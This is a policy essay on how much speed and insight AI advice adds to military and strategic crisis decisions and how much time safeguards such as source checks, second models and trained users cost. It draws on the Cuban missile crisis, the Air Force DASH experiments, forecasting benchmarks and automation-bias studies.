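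But the advisers now had a much clearer idea of what a strike would involve. The Joint Chiefs planned 800 sorties. McNamara expected them to destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best, kill several thousand Russians and probably lead to an invasion, after which the United States might lose control of events. The blockade had also become a separate option. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, suggested starting with it and bombing later if the Soviets kept building. The speechwriter Theodore Sorensen denied that this was the last chance, since the build-up would stop if Soviet ships did not force their way through. The president chose the blockade and, in case it failed, had the military prepare a strike.

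After five days of work, the government still had no firm estimate of how many missiles a strike would destroy. McNamara put the maximum at two-thirds. At a meeting the next day, Taylor recommended attacking the following morning without warning. *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense*, CIA director McCone's record of that meeting, gives "a 90 per cent probability", apparently of destroying all the missiles.

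If President Kennedy had made a final decision on October 16, he would probably have chosen an air strike, since he said he expected to order one. This isn't certain, because Bundy wanted to keep a political option open and the military preferred a few days to prepare. According to University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, the morning ended with the Pentagon studying a quick strike, possibly followed by an invasion, while the State Department looked for ways to act without losing allies.

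An invasion of Cuba would have been more dangerous than the American officials considering it knew. On October 20 McNamara put the number of Soviet personnel there at 6,000 to 8,000, but the Nuclear Museum says 41,902 soldiers were deployed. They had nearly 100 tactical nuclear weapons that American intelligence never identified, including cruise missiles 15 miles from the US base at Guantanamo, according to the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Pentagon documents put American casualties at 18,500 in the first ten days of an invasion, even without a nuclear explosion.

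In *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy (1969) wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would have carried "far greater risks". He added that time to deliberate is available in most great crises, though not all. His memoir calls for some caution, because *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) traces the heroic view of his role back to it, and the October 20 minutes show him repeating Taylor's argument about the last chance. But the transcript and the minutes show the options changing, so the case for deliberation doesn't depend on his memory.

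Waiting gave Kennedy a better option, but time alone did not produce the better choice. Bundy had defended the political option on the first day, but by the fifth he was backing an air strike, along with Taylor and the Joint Chiefs. Another president might have ordered the strike after the same five days. The United States Institute of Peace has published an analysis that makes a similar point about personality. The extra days also did not reveal the warheads, which reached Cuba on October 4 and were never detected there by American intelligence, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022).

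In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy could wait partly because Moscow did not know he had discovered the missiles. On the first day, McNamara guessed that the secret would last about a week. A government that learned of a threat at the same time as the public would have less time to think, though probably still days.

### When moving first creates facts

Land grabs are better examples for defenders of strategic speed. In a fait accompli, one state makes a change without another's consent, and the other state must accept the change or try to reverse it. *Salami Tactics* (2021) explains that reversal is especially hard when it would require a direct military confrontation. The state that moved first has then left its opponent to decide whether to start fighting.

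Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 is the standard example of a fait accompli. Ukraine lost 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and most of its navy, with one Ukrainian casualty, according to the U.S. Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*. Such seizures are common. The political scientist Dan Altman has studied 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024 and found that small seizures have replaced large invasions as the main method, according to a summary by the Dickey Center at Dartmouth College.

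These cases do reward speed for the state under attack. It has the most options before foreign troops have settled in, so a warning that arrives a day earlier could matter a great deal. If AI could provide that warning and a limit on its use delayed it, the objection to the limit would be strong.

The attacker's success is weaker evidence that fast decisions help. A state planning a land grab chooses the date and can prepare for months, so it may win through surprise even if its leaders decide slowly. It may also misjudge the response. According to the Dickey Center's summary, miscalculated land grabs started many of the wars since 1945.

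The Soviet deployment in Cuba was an attempt at a fait accompli. According to the Nuclear Museum, Moscow planned for the Americans to find out only when it was too late to stop it. The Soviets moved first and got dozens of missiles onto the island, but then agreed to remove them. Kennedy's blockade helped because it left the Soviets to decide whether to use force at sea. He also made concessions. He offered not to invade Cuba, and his brother told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles in Turkey would soon be gone. The United States got the deployment reversed without deciding quickly.

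### The OODA loop in strategy

Although deliberation can be very valuable, speed became the standard measure of good command, partly because of the OODA loop. Price (2023) says that the loop underpins the US military's plans for linking its forces across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace.

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that Boyd never meant the OODA loop to fully explain victory at the strategic level. Boyd expected decision cycles to lengthen as an organization tried to control more levels and issues, and wanted the fast rhythm of lower levels to fit within the slower rhythm above them. It may therefore be appropriate for a squadron to react in seconds and for the government it serves to take a week to decide. Some of Johnson's other arguments rest on what AI could not do in 2022 and have aged badly, but this one does not depend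 on AI's capabilities.

Greenwood and Hoffman, two retired Marine officers who admire Boyd, also conclude in *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* that his loop needs changing for strategy. They replace its steps with discovery, design, decision, and dissemination with monitoring. They think strategists need to identify the right problem more than to decide fast, and that they do this through discussion among commanders, staffs and allies, whereas a pilot thinks alone. Daniels adds that a government contains many loops running at different speeds, so hurrying all of them can let one bad observation affect many decisions.

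These levels overlap, however, and Johnson warns that tactical decisions can have strategic effects. On October 27, 1962, an antiaircraft missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy's advisers were almost unanimous in wanting to bomb the antiaircraft sites the next morning, according to his brother's memoir. The president held back, and the next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the nuclear missiles from Cuba. Whoever fired at the plane may have had only minutes to decide, but the shot could have ended days of diplomacy. A limit that exempts every fast military decision can therefore exempt some that affect a crisis the president is trying to manage.

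Acting at the right moment is also different from deciding quickly. In *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat*, Luft (2023), a Canadian officer, compares war with martial arts and observes that if the fastest fighter always won, many battles would have ended differently. An earlier version of the essay, published under the same title by The Strategy Bridge, borrows the term "half-beat" from Bruce Lee. A fighter moves slowly until the opponent has adapted to the pace and then suddenly speeds up, or starts quickly and delays the last blow until the opponent is out of position. Either way, the fighter benefits from being able to move fast but doesn't always do so.

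Similarly, McNamara had planners prepare for every option so that the military could act soon after Kennedy decided. This gave Kennedy much of the benefit of speed without requiring him to choose early. At sea, his administration deliberately slowed things down. The Navy's standard rules let local commanders use force to make a ship submit to a search. But the National Security Archive reports that Kennedy and his advisers supervised the blockade closely to prevent premature boardings and give the Soviets as much time as possible to react.

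### Fast analysis and fast commitment

"Faster decisions" can mean that a staff understands a situation sooner, or that a leader commits to a response sooner. Let W be the decision window, A the time the staff needs to detect and analyze the event, and E the time it takes to carry out an order before it is too late. The time left for deliberation is

D = W − A − E.

If a missile will land in 15 minutes, and analysis takes five minutes and transmitting an order takes four, the president has six minutes to think. AI that cut the analysis to three minutes would give the president eight. These figures are illustrative, but they show how faster analysis can allow a slower, more careful choice. Committing quickly, by contrast, leaves some of the time available to think unused. A president who orders an air strike on the first morning of a week-long crisis has given up most of that time, however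 good the morning's analysis was.

The strongest example of useful speed from 1962 concerns intelligence analysis. O'Brien describes how American intelligence photographed the *Aleksandrovsk*, a Soviet cargo ship, loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba just before the crisis. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963. With software that linked them in time, Kennedy's advisers could have learned that there were probably warheads on the island. On October 16 McNamara called locating the warheads one of the most important things the government could do, and on October 20 the CIA director admitted that nobody knew whether they had arrived.

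Faster analysis might well have made Kennedy's government less likely to attack. McNamara said on the first day that if he saw a warhead at a site with a launcher able to fire it, he would "strongly urge against the air attack". The evidence from the *Aleksandrovsk* would not have proved that a warhead was at such a site, but it would have strengthened the case against attacking. A limit that prevented AI from making this connection could have been harmful even though Kennedy had days to decide.

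The effect of faster assessments depends on what leaders do with the time they save. If an assessment arrives at noon instead of midnight, a president can spend the extra twelve hours questioning it or come under pressure to act by one o'clock. Checking a source takes time, but very little of a week's deliberation.

The table applies these distinctions to the four cases and to land grabs. The windows are rough, so an official should estimate the actual window before relying on the last column.

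| Decision | Decision window | Gain from acting first | Can anyone undo the act? | What speed is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air battle management | Seconds to minutes | Large, since the first to fire may survive | A fighter can turn back; its missile can't | A great deal, for both analysis and commitment |
| Missile defense | Seconds to minutes after detection | Large, since a late interceptor is useless | No, but a wasted interceptor costs little unless it hits an aircraft | A great deal, so most checks must come before an attack |
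| Response to a nuclear warning | Minutes if forces must launch before impact, longer if enough will survive | Disputed, and smaller when more forces can survive | No | Fast analysis is valuable; fast commitment makes sense only if waiting would destroy the ability to respond |
| Response to a land grab | Perhaps hours to days | Often large until the attacker has settled in | Troop movements, usually; fighting, no | Early warning and prepared options are worth a lot |
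| Strategic crisis | Days to weeks | Often small, but it can grow as the threat does | A blockade, mostly; an air strike, no | Fast analysis helps if leaders keep the time it saves; fast commitment can be disastrous |

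## How much speed and insight AI advice adds

AI advice can give leaders more time to think, but only if it speeds up analysis. Opponents of limits assume that it does, and that it also provides insight a staff would otherwise lack. The most detailed public measurements come from a 2025 series of US Air Force experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH).

### The DASH experiments

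The Air Force held DASH 2 in Las Vegas in July 2025. Six companies and one military team built tools to help battle managers with a narrow task, choosing the best available weapon to destroy an already identified target. The developers watched crews do the job unaided and then had two weeks to build their software. In the final demonstrations, the organizers compared crews using the tools with crews working without them.

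The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that AI tools made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as the crews alone. The tools were only about as accurate as people, so the measured gain was in speed and quantity. The department adds that one change to an algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, but this is a projection.

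Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes for a single problem. The extra solutions are therefore useful only if software also shortens the list, and the crew then depends on software to rank the solutions as well as generate them.

In DASH 3, in September 2025, people and software had the harder task of producing whole courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft after an attack on their home base, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Seven teams took part, six of them from industry, along with American, Canadian and British operators. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took around 19 minutes, and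 only 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97%.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, called the tools "up to 90% faster than traditional methods". A 90% cut from 19 minutes would leave almost two minutes, so he may have been using a different baseline.

We know little about how the Air Force scored the plans. Ohlund said the tools accounted for risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* reports who judged the plans, how many there were or what made one invalid. An invalid plan might have lost an aircraft or needed a small correction. One American participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the tools' outputs "about 80% solutions",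 good enough to build on but not finished. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, the false or irrelevant outputs that language models sometimes produce. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organizers added effects such as airfield closures by hand.

### What the 97% figure measures

The comparison is between the best tool and people in general. Picking the best tool after the test tends to overstate its ability, because the winner is usually lucky as well as good. Suppose seven tools are equally good and each produces valid plans 80% of the time. If judges score 20 plans from each, the top score will be about 91% on average. With 200 plans each, it will be about 84%. An official deciding whether to buy or restrict such tools would want to know the average tool's score, or the winner's score on a second set of problems.

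Luck was probably not the main reason for the 97%. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the company behind the winning tool had reformatted all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. The time of less than a minute does not include that work. An air operations center could do much of it in peacetime for its own aircraft and missiles, but could not prepare data on a crisis nobody foresaw.

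The scenario also favored software because the facts in the briefing were all true and did not change. People and tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including figures on how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given target. Under pressure, the people often forgot or misremembered these details, while the best tools did not. A real commander, however, has to decide which reports to believe while an enemy tries to mislead him. DASH 3 therefore tested how well software searches for a plan once the facts are settled, but did little to test the orientation step of Boyd's loop.

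The human baseline was low partly by design. The organizers gave people an hour to solve problems outside their normal training and deliberately put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience in electronic warfare. Participants also had to work with unclassified approximations of the networks and data they knew. An experienced staff using its own systems would probably get more than 48% right. Still, tired people do face unfamiliar problems in war, and these tools may help most in those conditions.

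Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps that the Air Force team lists for producing a plan that forces can carry out, so making it 19 times faster would not make the whole process 19 times faster. If each step took 19 minutes, the process would take 247 minutes, and cutting one step to a minute would save 18 minutes, or about 7%. The real steps surely differ in length, and Ohlund expects software to help with the other 12 as well. He also said that none of the six industry tools was ready for operational use.

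Outside evidence is scarce. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) note in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that military secrecy leaves few public evaluations of software that plans from start to finish. Results also become outdated quickly. Military Strategy Magazine reported that language models lacked reliable calculation, geographic reasoning and long-term memory in trials with theater-level Army staff at the US Army War College. Models have since become far better at mathematics, so those trials are a reason to test current models but don't show how well they perform.

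Wartime use gives the claim about speed more support. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe the Maven Smart System, which American forces use to find and identify targets. They cite earlier research that 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly gave commanders, within minutes, information that used to take hours or days. These gains are large, but they concern targeting, and the speed at which information arrives doesn't show how many targets were correct.

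### An AI adviser in a Taiwan crisis

Unlike targeting officers, a president's advisers may not know what they want from an AI tool. In Chivvis and Kavanagh's workshop on a Taiwan blockade, the experts had questions about the hypothetical AI assistant that they wanted answered before relying on it, and these seemed likely to slow the discussion. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the human specialists. The assistant gave them more material to weigh and authenticate.

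Part of the delay came from what others might be doing with AI. The scenario included a fake video of Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. Even if American officials soon recognized it as fake, the public reaction could push Congress to demand a tougher response, which the president would also have to deal with.

Chivvis and Kavanagh then told the experts that China had built an AI system deep into its decision-making and removed people from the process. A government might do this, and announce it, to convince others that it was committed to escalating. The experts found China's intentions much harder to read, because they couldn't tell whether a person or a machine had chosen a given move. An aggressive act might reflect the leadership's wishes, a deliberate design choice or a malfunction. Officials who assumed the act was intentional might respond too strongly and destabilize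 the crisis.

Some of the insight that AI provides about a rival may go toward answering questions raised by the rival's own use of AI. An American staff could therefore have better software than before and still understand Beijing less well. Limiting American AI advice would not remove the uncertainty created by China's use of AI.

The workshop is much weaker evidence about speed than DASH. Chivvis and Kavanagh did not time the experts, run a second group without the assistant, or give anyone a working system. The experts were also new to the assistant. Advisers who had used a system for a year would presumably ask fewer questions about it, and Chivvis and Kavanagh recommend training for that reason. They also think a slower discussion could be worthwhile if the assistant reduced groupthink or kept leaders from fixing on the first option they heard. But they see a risk that the United States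 could lose the initiative, which is the same worry behind the decision-advantage argument, except that here AI advice causes the delay.

The agencies with the most money are likely to build the best AI systems, and an assistant built by the Defense Department might recommend different actions from one built elsewhere. On October 16, 1962, Kennedy's advisers talked mostly about an air strike. A military assistant that gave detailed advice on strikes but little on diplomacy could have made that imbalance worse, even if its answers were accurate.

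### Forecasts

Insight is harder to measure than speed, but forecasting is a usable test of it, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. A leader in a crisis needs forecasts of what the rival will do next and how allies will react.

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The result depends on choosing good bots, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by about 12 points. Individually, four professionals beat every bot.

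AI forecasts can be a substantial gain even if they are no more accurate than those of experts. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A staff that could get forecasts of similar quality overnight would have insight it would otherwise lack. This is probably the best evidence for AI advice in a crisis that lasts several days.

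The result may not carry over to such a crisis. Metaculus's examples of typical questions from its spring contest include how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by a certain date. Forecasters can use company records and press coverage to answer questions like these. A president is more likely to ask whether a particular general will obey an order, and there may be few similar cases to learn from.

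The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that leading models had probably caught up with the best human forecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from people working largely alone, and that the questions are unlike the novel geopolitical ones, with little data, that decision-makers bring to the firm. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it provides superforecasts to clients. Its complaint about old forecasts is largely out of date, since the Metaculus contests use fresh human forecasts, but its objection to the questions still holds.

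Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched the market's forecasts of US interest-rate decisions, but relied heavily on market prices. If a system performs well by following public prices, it will have less information to use when the facts are secret. In the first week of the Cuban missile crisis, for example, the public did not know about the missiles, so no market could have priced the chance of an American air strike on them.

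A leader choosing between options needs conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if the government takes each option. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought that AI had improved but still trailed the top superforecasters. They expected a better measurement within a few months.

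Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a president. Suppose half of all crises are grave and half are mild. In grave crises, presidents order a blockade 80% of the time, and war follows 30% of the time with a blockade and 40% without one. In mild crises, they order a blockade 20% of the time, and war follows 2% of the time with one and 4% without. In this invented example, a blockade makes war less likely in both kinds of crisis. But war follows 24% of crises with a blockade and only 11% of those without one, because presidents mostly order blockades in grave crises. A system asked "If we blockade, will there be war?" could correctly answer 24% and steer the president away from the safer choice.

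To avoid this, a forecaster has to compare cases that are alike except for the blockade. Alexander suggests that AI systems could make these comparisons by forecasting many combinations of circumstances, which would be impractical for people. No one has yet shown how well this works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing it on a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

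### Guesses

An adviser can be well informed and still dangerous if it guesses when it does not know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it can't answer a factual question correctly. The results for fall 2026 differ widely (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026; *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

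| Model | Developer | Month of report | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November | 59% |

These rates cover only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of its answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of all the questions right. Out of 100 questions, that leaves 42, and it guessed wrongly on about five of them. Someone who acted on every answer it gave would be acting on a false one about 7% of the time. A model that also got 58 right but guessed wrongly on half of the other 42 would give 21 false answers, or about 27% of all the answers it gave.

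The reader of an intelligence assessment sees only the model's answers and may not be able to tell which are guesses. The choice of model can therefore affect a president's briefing as much as a restriction on AI does. Overall ability is a poor guide to how often a model guesses. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on the firm's general index but had the highest guessing rate in the table.

However, the firm tested general factual knowledge, and a CIA tool would usually have documents to work from. The DASH 3 developers had their tools rely on data that people had already verified, a common way to reduce hallucinations, which may be why Ohlund's team saw none. The rates in the table are best read as a warning about questions the documents do not answer.

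### People and AI advice together

Accurate advice improves a decision only if people accept it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Suppose an operator identifies aircraft correctly 70% of the time and an algorithm does so 95% of the time. If the operator accepts the algorithm's answer in half of their disagreements, the final decisions will be right 82.5% of the time, so half of the possible gain is lost. If the operator always accepts it, the decisions will be right 95% of the time, but the operator will catch none of the algorithm's mistakes.

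Kahn and colleagues tested how people handle such advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point decided whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy, using the shape of the wings and tail. Each cadet did ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds to look at the picture. After answering, they usually received a recommendation, described as coming from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing. They compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

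The cadets showed less automation bias. In the easier rounds with an algorithm, they switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those figures include rounds with correct advice, where this mistake was impossible. For rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, AI background and practice scores.

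Both groups seemed to reject good advice far more often, in 44.4% of rounds for the cadets and 45.1% for the public. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. But the figures probably overstate it. Kahn and colleagues counted people as rejecting correct advice if they kept their first answer. They say they selected rounds in which the algorithm disagreed with that answer, but they count 516 rounds for the cadets, nearly all of the roughly 524 easier rounds with an algorithm that the design should have produced. They therefore seem to have included many rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet, who then had no reason to switch. They also acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are sure of it rather than because they distrust the software.

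The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told it had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. The public barely distinguished between the two. Telling trained users about a system's testing may therefore help them rely on it appropriately. The experiment cannot show that West Point's training caused the difference, and it provides little evidence about senior officials who have hours to read an assessment. It also did not cover errors of omission, in which people miss something because the software did not flag it.

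A larger experiment also found more distrust than automation bias. Researchers rebuilt a targeting aid used in combat and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants tended to reject its advice, especially when an attack could cause heavy collateral damage. When the recommendations came with explanations, participants rejected fewer of them and considered them more thoughtfully.

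Distrust of automated systems can be as deadly as automation bias. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian in time, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate tools than with tools whose accuracy varies, so better software may not prevent these errors. A president's staff that has read a hundred sound AI assessments may be less likely to question the next one. If so, weaker checking will offset part of the gain from more accurate advice, and the rare mistakes will be more likely to reach the president.

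There is less evidence on the people who would advise in a strategic crisis. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The survey used a conjoint design, which varies several features of a hypothetical system to see which ones affect people's answers. Lushenko found that the officers' trust in AI for strategic deliberation depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations together. This is consistent with the 2021 commission's view that safeguards can increase the use of AI. But officers who trust a system do not necessarily make better decisions with it.

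### Judging a claimed gain

Anyone who says that a limit would reduce speed or insight should specify the baseline. DASH 3 compared software with stressed people on unfamiliar problems. If a limit only required a check on AI advice, the staff would still have the software, so the relevant comparison would be between the same staff's work with unchecked and checked advice. For a ban, the comparison would be with the staff's best work without AI, using the ordinary search and planning software it already has.

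Evidence of a gain should also come from the kind of decision that the limit covers. The Las Vegas results apply mainly to battle managers. For a president choosing between a blockade and an air strike, evidence on conditional forecasts would be more useful, but AI is least proven at making them.

The measured time should include the time people need to understand a plan they receive from software, since people who write their own come to understand it as they work. In DASH 3, a tool that produced plans in one minute appeared to save 18 minutes. If an officer then needed six minutes to understand and check each of three plans, the total would be 19 minutes, the same as for people working alone, though the plans might still be better.

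An agency could directly measure how much speed and insight AI advice adds by giving similar staffs the same problem, some with AI advice and some without, and timing them from the first report to the final decision. Judges who did not know which staffs had used AI could then score the option each staff chose, rather than the options the software offered.

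## How much time each safeguard costs

Opponents of limits also assume that safeguards use up much of the time AI saves. They seldom say how long a safeguard takes, and the delay it causes depends largely on when people carry it out. Agencies can test a model, train its users and draw up a list of approved uses months before a crisis. During a crisis, a second model or a separate human team can work alongside the staff preparing the decision. Source checks, second approvals and waiting periods delay the decision directly, because the leader has to wait for them to finish.

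### The critical path

In project planning, the critical path is the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another. A safeguard delays a decision only if it makes this chain longer. Suppose a staff finishes an assessment at noon and a source check takes two hours. The check delays the decision by two hours if the president's advisers are ready to meet at noon, but not at all if they can't meet until six.

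A safeguard that starts at the same time as other work adds delay only if it takes longer than that work, and the delay is the difference between the two. For example, if the main staff needs 40 minutes to write its assessment and a second team needs 50 minutes to write its own, the second team adds ten minutes. The leader also has to wait while someone compares the two assessments.

Suppose a person takes 19 minutes to write a plan and software takes one, roughly as in DASH 3, and an officer needs five minutes to check the software's plan. The total is six minutes, so the staff keeps 13 of the 18 minutes saved, or 72%. If the plan fails the check and a person has to start from scratch, that adds another 19 minutes. With 97% of plans valid, the average rises only to 6.6 minutes. With 70% valid, it is 11.7 minutes, and the staff keeps 41% of the saving. Skipping the check would avoid that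 loss, but it would also let the invalid plans through.

A five-minute check takes up half of a ten-minute warning window but 0.7% of a 12-hour crisis cycle, in which leaders might meet, act and hear how the other side responded. If detecting an attack takes three of the ten minutes and transmitting an order takes four, the president has only three minutes left, which is too short for the check.

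### How long checking takes

Checking a 19-minute plan would plausibly take about five minutes. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's comparison of AI models with experienced professionals in 44 occupations, the professionals reported taking an average of 404 minutes per task. Expert graders took 109 minutes to assess a model's version, or 27% as long, and 27% of 19 minutes is about five minutes.

The comparison gives opponents of limits some support, because human checking can use up most of the time a fast model saves. GPT-5, a 2025 model, produced its drafts 90 times faster than the professionals did the work. Once the researchers counted the time for reviewing drafts and redoing the unsatisfactory ones, the speedup shrank to between 1.12 and 1.39 times. Better models need less redoing, but as Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages*, review alone would hold this workflow to about 3.6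 times the unaided speed even if every draft were perfect. However, much of the 109 minutes of review must have gone on reading and understanding the work. A commander's staff would have to do that anyway before using a plan, so a limit adds only the time beyond what a careful staff would already spend.

Checking an AI's draft can also be quick, even when it takes longer than producing the draft. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in medicine, describes software that drafted the notes of a 15-minute appointment in about a minute. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

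Nobody seems to have published figures on how long it takes to check the sources in an intelligence assessment, but an official can estimate it. If an assessment cites 40 reports and an analyst needs three minutes for each, the check takes two hours. Four analysts could divide the list and finish in 30 minutes, because they can check each citation separately. If only eight citations support the claims the president's choice depends on, the four could check those in six minutes and do the rest while the advisers talk.

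Lijo offers a way to estimate how long a check should last. Let q be the probability that a draft contains an error, κ the average time it takes to find one, R the time needed to repair it, and c the time lost later if it gets through. Assume that the chance of still having missed an error after V minutes is e^(−V/κ). Each further minute of checking is then worthwhile until

V = κ ln(q(c − R)/κ).

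With errors in 10% of drafts, κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, the best length for a check is about 12 minutes. If a missed error does a hundred times as much damage, the best length rises to about 35 minutes. The formula ignores deadlines, and no one can measure the harm of a war in minutes, but it shows that very high stakes may justify half an hour of checking but not days.

Under the same assumptions, a check catches more errors in its early minutes than in later ones. A five-minute check catches 63% of errors and a ten-minute check 86%. Lijo found a similar pattern with an AI reviewer checking financial briefs that each contained a planted error. The reviewer caught 32% of the errors when allowed to look up one of nine figures, 48% with three and 100% with all nine. A staff short of time should therefore shorten a check before dropping it.

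### How many errors people catch

Checks are worth their time only if they find mistakes, and the evidence, mostly from medicine, is mixed. *For the record* cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the false description, and the sixth, who was the least experienced, left it in.

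Other results are worse. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI note-taking tools, cites a vendor's preprint in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while the vendor's automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The vendor has an interest in showing a large gap, and some of the flagged errors may be false alarms. But if even half of them are real, the clinicians missed about half of the faulty notes.

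People who use an AI tool may also finish sooner but do worse work. Lijo reanalyzes an experiment in which consultants did a business task that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time, compared with 37.7 minutes and 84.5% for those without AI. By Lijo's calculation, using the tool saved time overall only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes, which is unlikely in a strategic crisis.

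The source check has an advantage over many of these tasks because it is fairly simple to confirm that a report exists and supports the claim. People defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education. But *For the record* notes that omissions are especially hard to spot, since the reader has to recognize that something is absent. If an assessment leaves out the one intercepted call that contradicts it, every source it cites can still pass the check. Catching the omission requires someone who has read the raw reports independently, so a second team is a better safeguard here than a longer source check.

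### Trained users and second models

Training users before a crisis takes no time during one, but it doesn't replace checking. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious cases, with the option of consulting advice from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians whose advice contained planted errors in three of the cases had diagnostic scores 14 percentage points lower than those of colleagues whose advice had no planted errors. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have reduced the effect of the errors, but it clearly did not eliminate it.

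A second model can review a draft while advisers are reading it, so it may add no delay. For *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-generated code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written them found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a model from another company found 56.7%. The pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the outside model, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from using two different models. Newer models would probably find more errors, but models tend to miss the same ones. Song cites an analysis of one leaderboard in which two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

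People can also work while the software is running. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that users record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation, so that it doesn't anchor their judgment. An analyst can write two sentences on what Beijing is probably doing while the software is still sorting the reports. This adds very little time, and a later reviewer can use the note to see whether the AI changed the analyst's mind.

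### How a check becomes a formality

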